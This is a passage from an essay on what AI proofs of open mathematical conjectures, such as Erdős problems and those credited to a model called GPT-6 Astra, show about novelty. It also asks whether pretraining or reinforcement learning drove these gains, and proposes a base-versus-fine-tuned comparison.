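Even a correct and important proof may not contain a new idea. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom consider three of the later solutions, including the one about unit distances, a watershed, because mathematicians had worked on those problems for years. But they warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to recognise what is new. A model that solved an open problem by combining techniques from several fields would have gone beyond every individual mathematician on that problem, but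 it would still have relied on concepts that people invented, and success in Byrnes's sealed box would require much more than that.

### What changed together

When a model proves an open conjecture, the whole system has exceeded human work on that problem, but the proof doesn't show whether pretraining alone could have done so or whether reward made the difference. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, developers changed the pretraining data, model size, the amount of reinforcement learning, the time models spend reasoning and the tools they can use. The growth in time horizons doesn't show which of these changes was responsible either.

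Epoch's agent can delegate work to other agents and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. On a different set of open conjectures, neither feature improved accuracy over a simple agent with few tools. This suggests that much of the ability comes from the models, although better search may matter more for harder problems.

The results a model is known for also depend on which problems people give it. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who points out that after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. Some of the ability that looked new in Astra may have been present in earlier models that nobody had asked. However, the people who asked the older models already knew that the problem had a solution within reach,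 which gave those models an advantage.

Separating the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning is harder, because laboratories rarely release the base models of their strongest systems. The evidence on goal pursuit has the same problem. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate which changes worked.

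A company could run the comparison privately and publish only the scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's exam results in 2023. It would give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 68 conjectures, tools and budget. The base model would need a prompt full of worked examples to use the tools, so a score of zero might reflect a poor prompt. Solving even a few conjectures would be much more informative, because no one could attribute the base model's proofs to training by reward.
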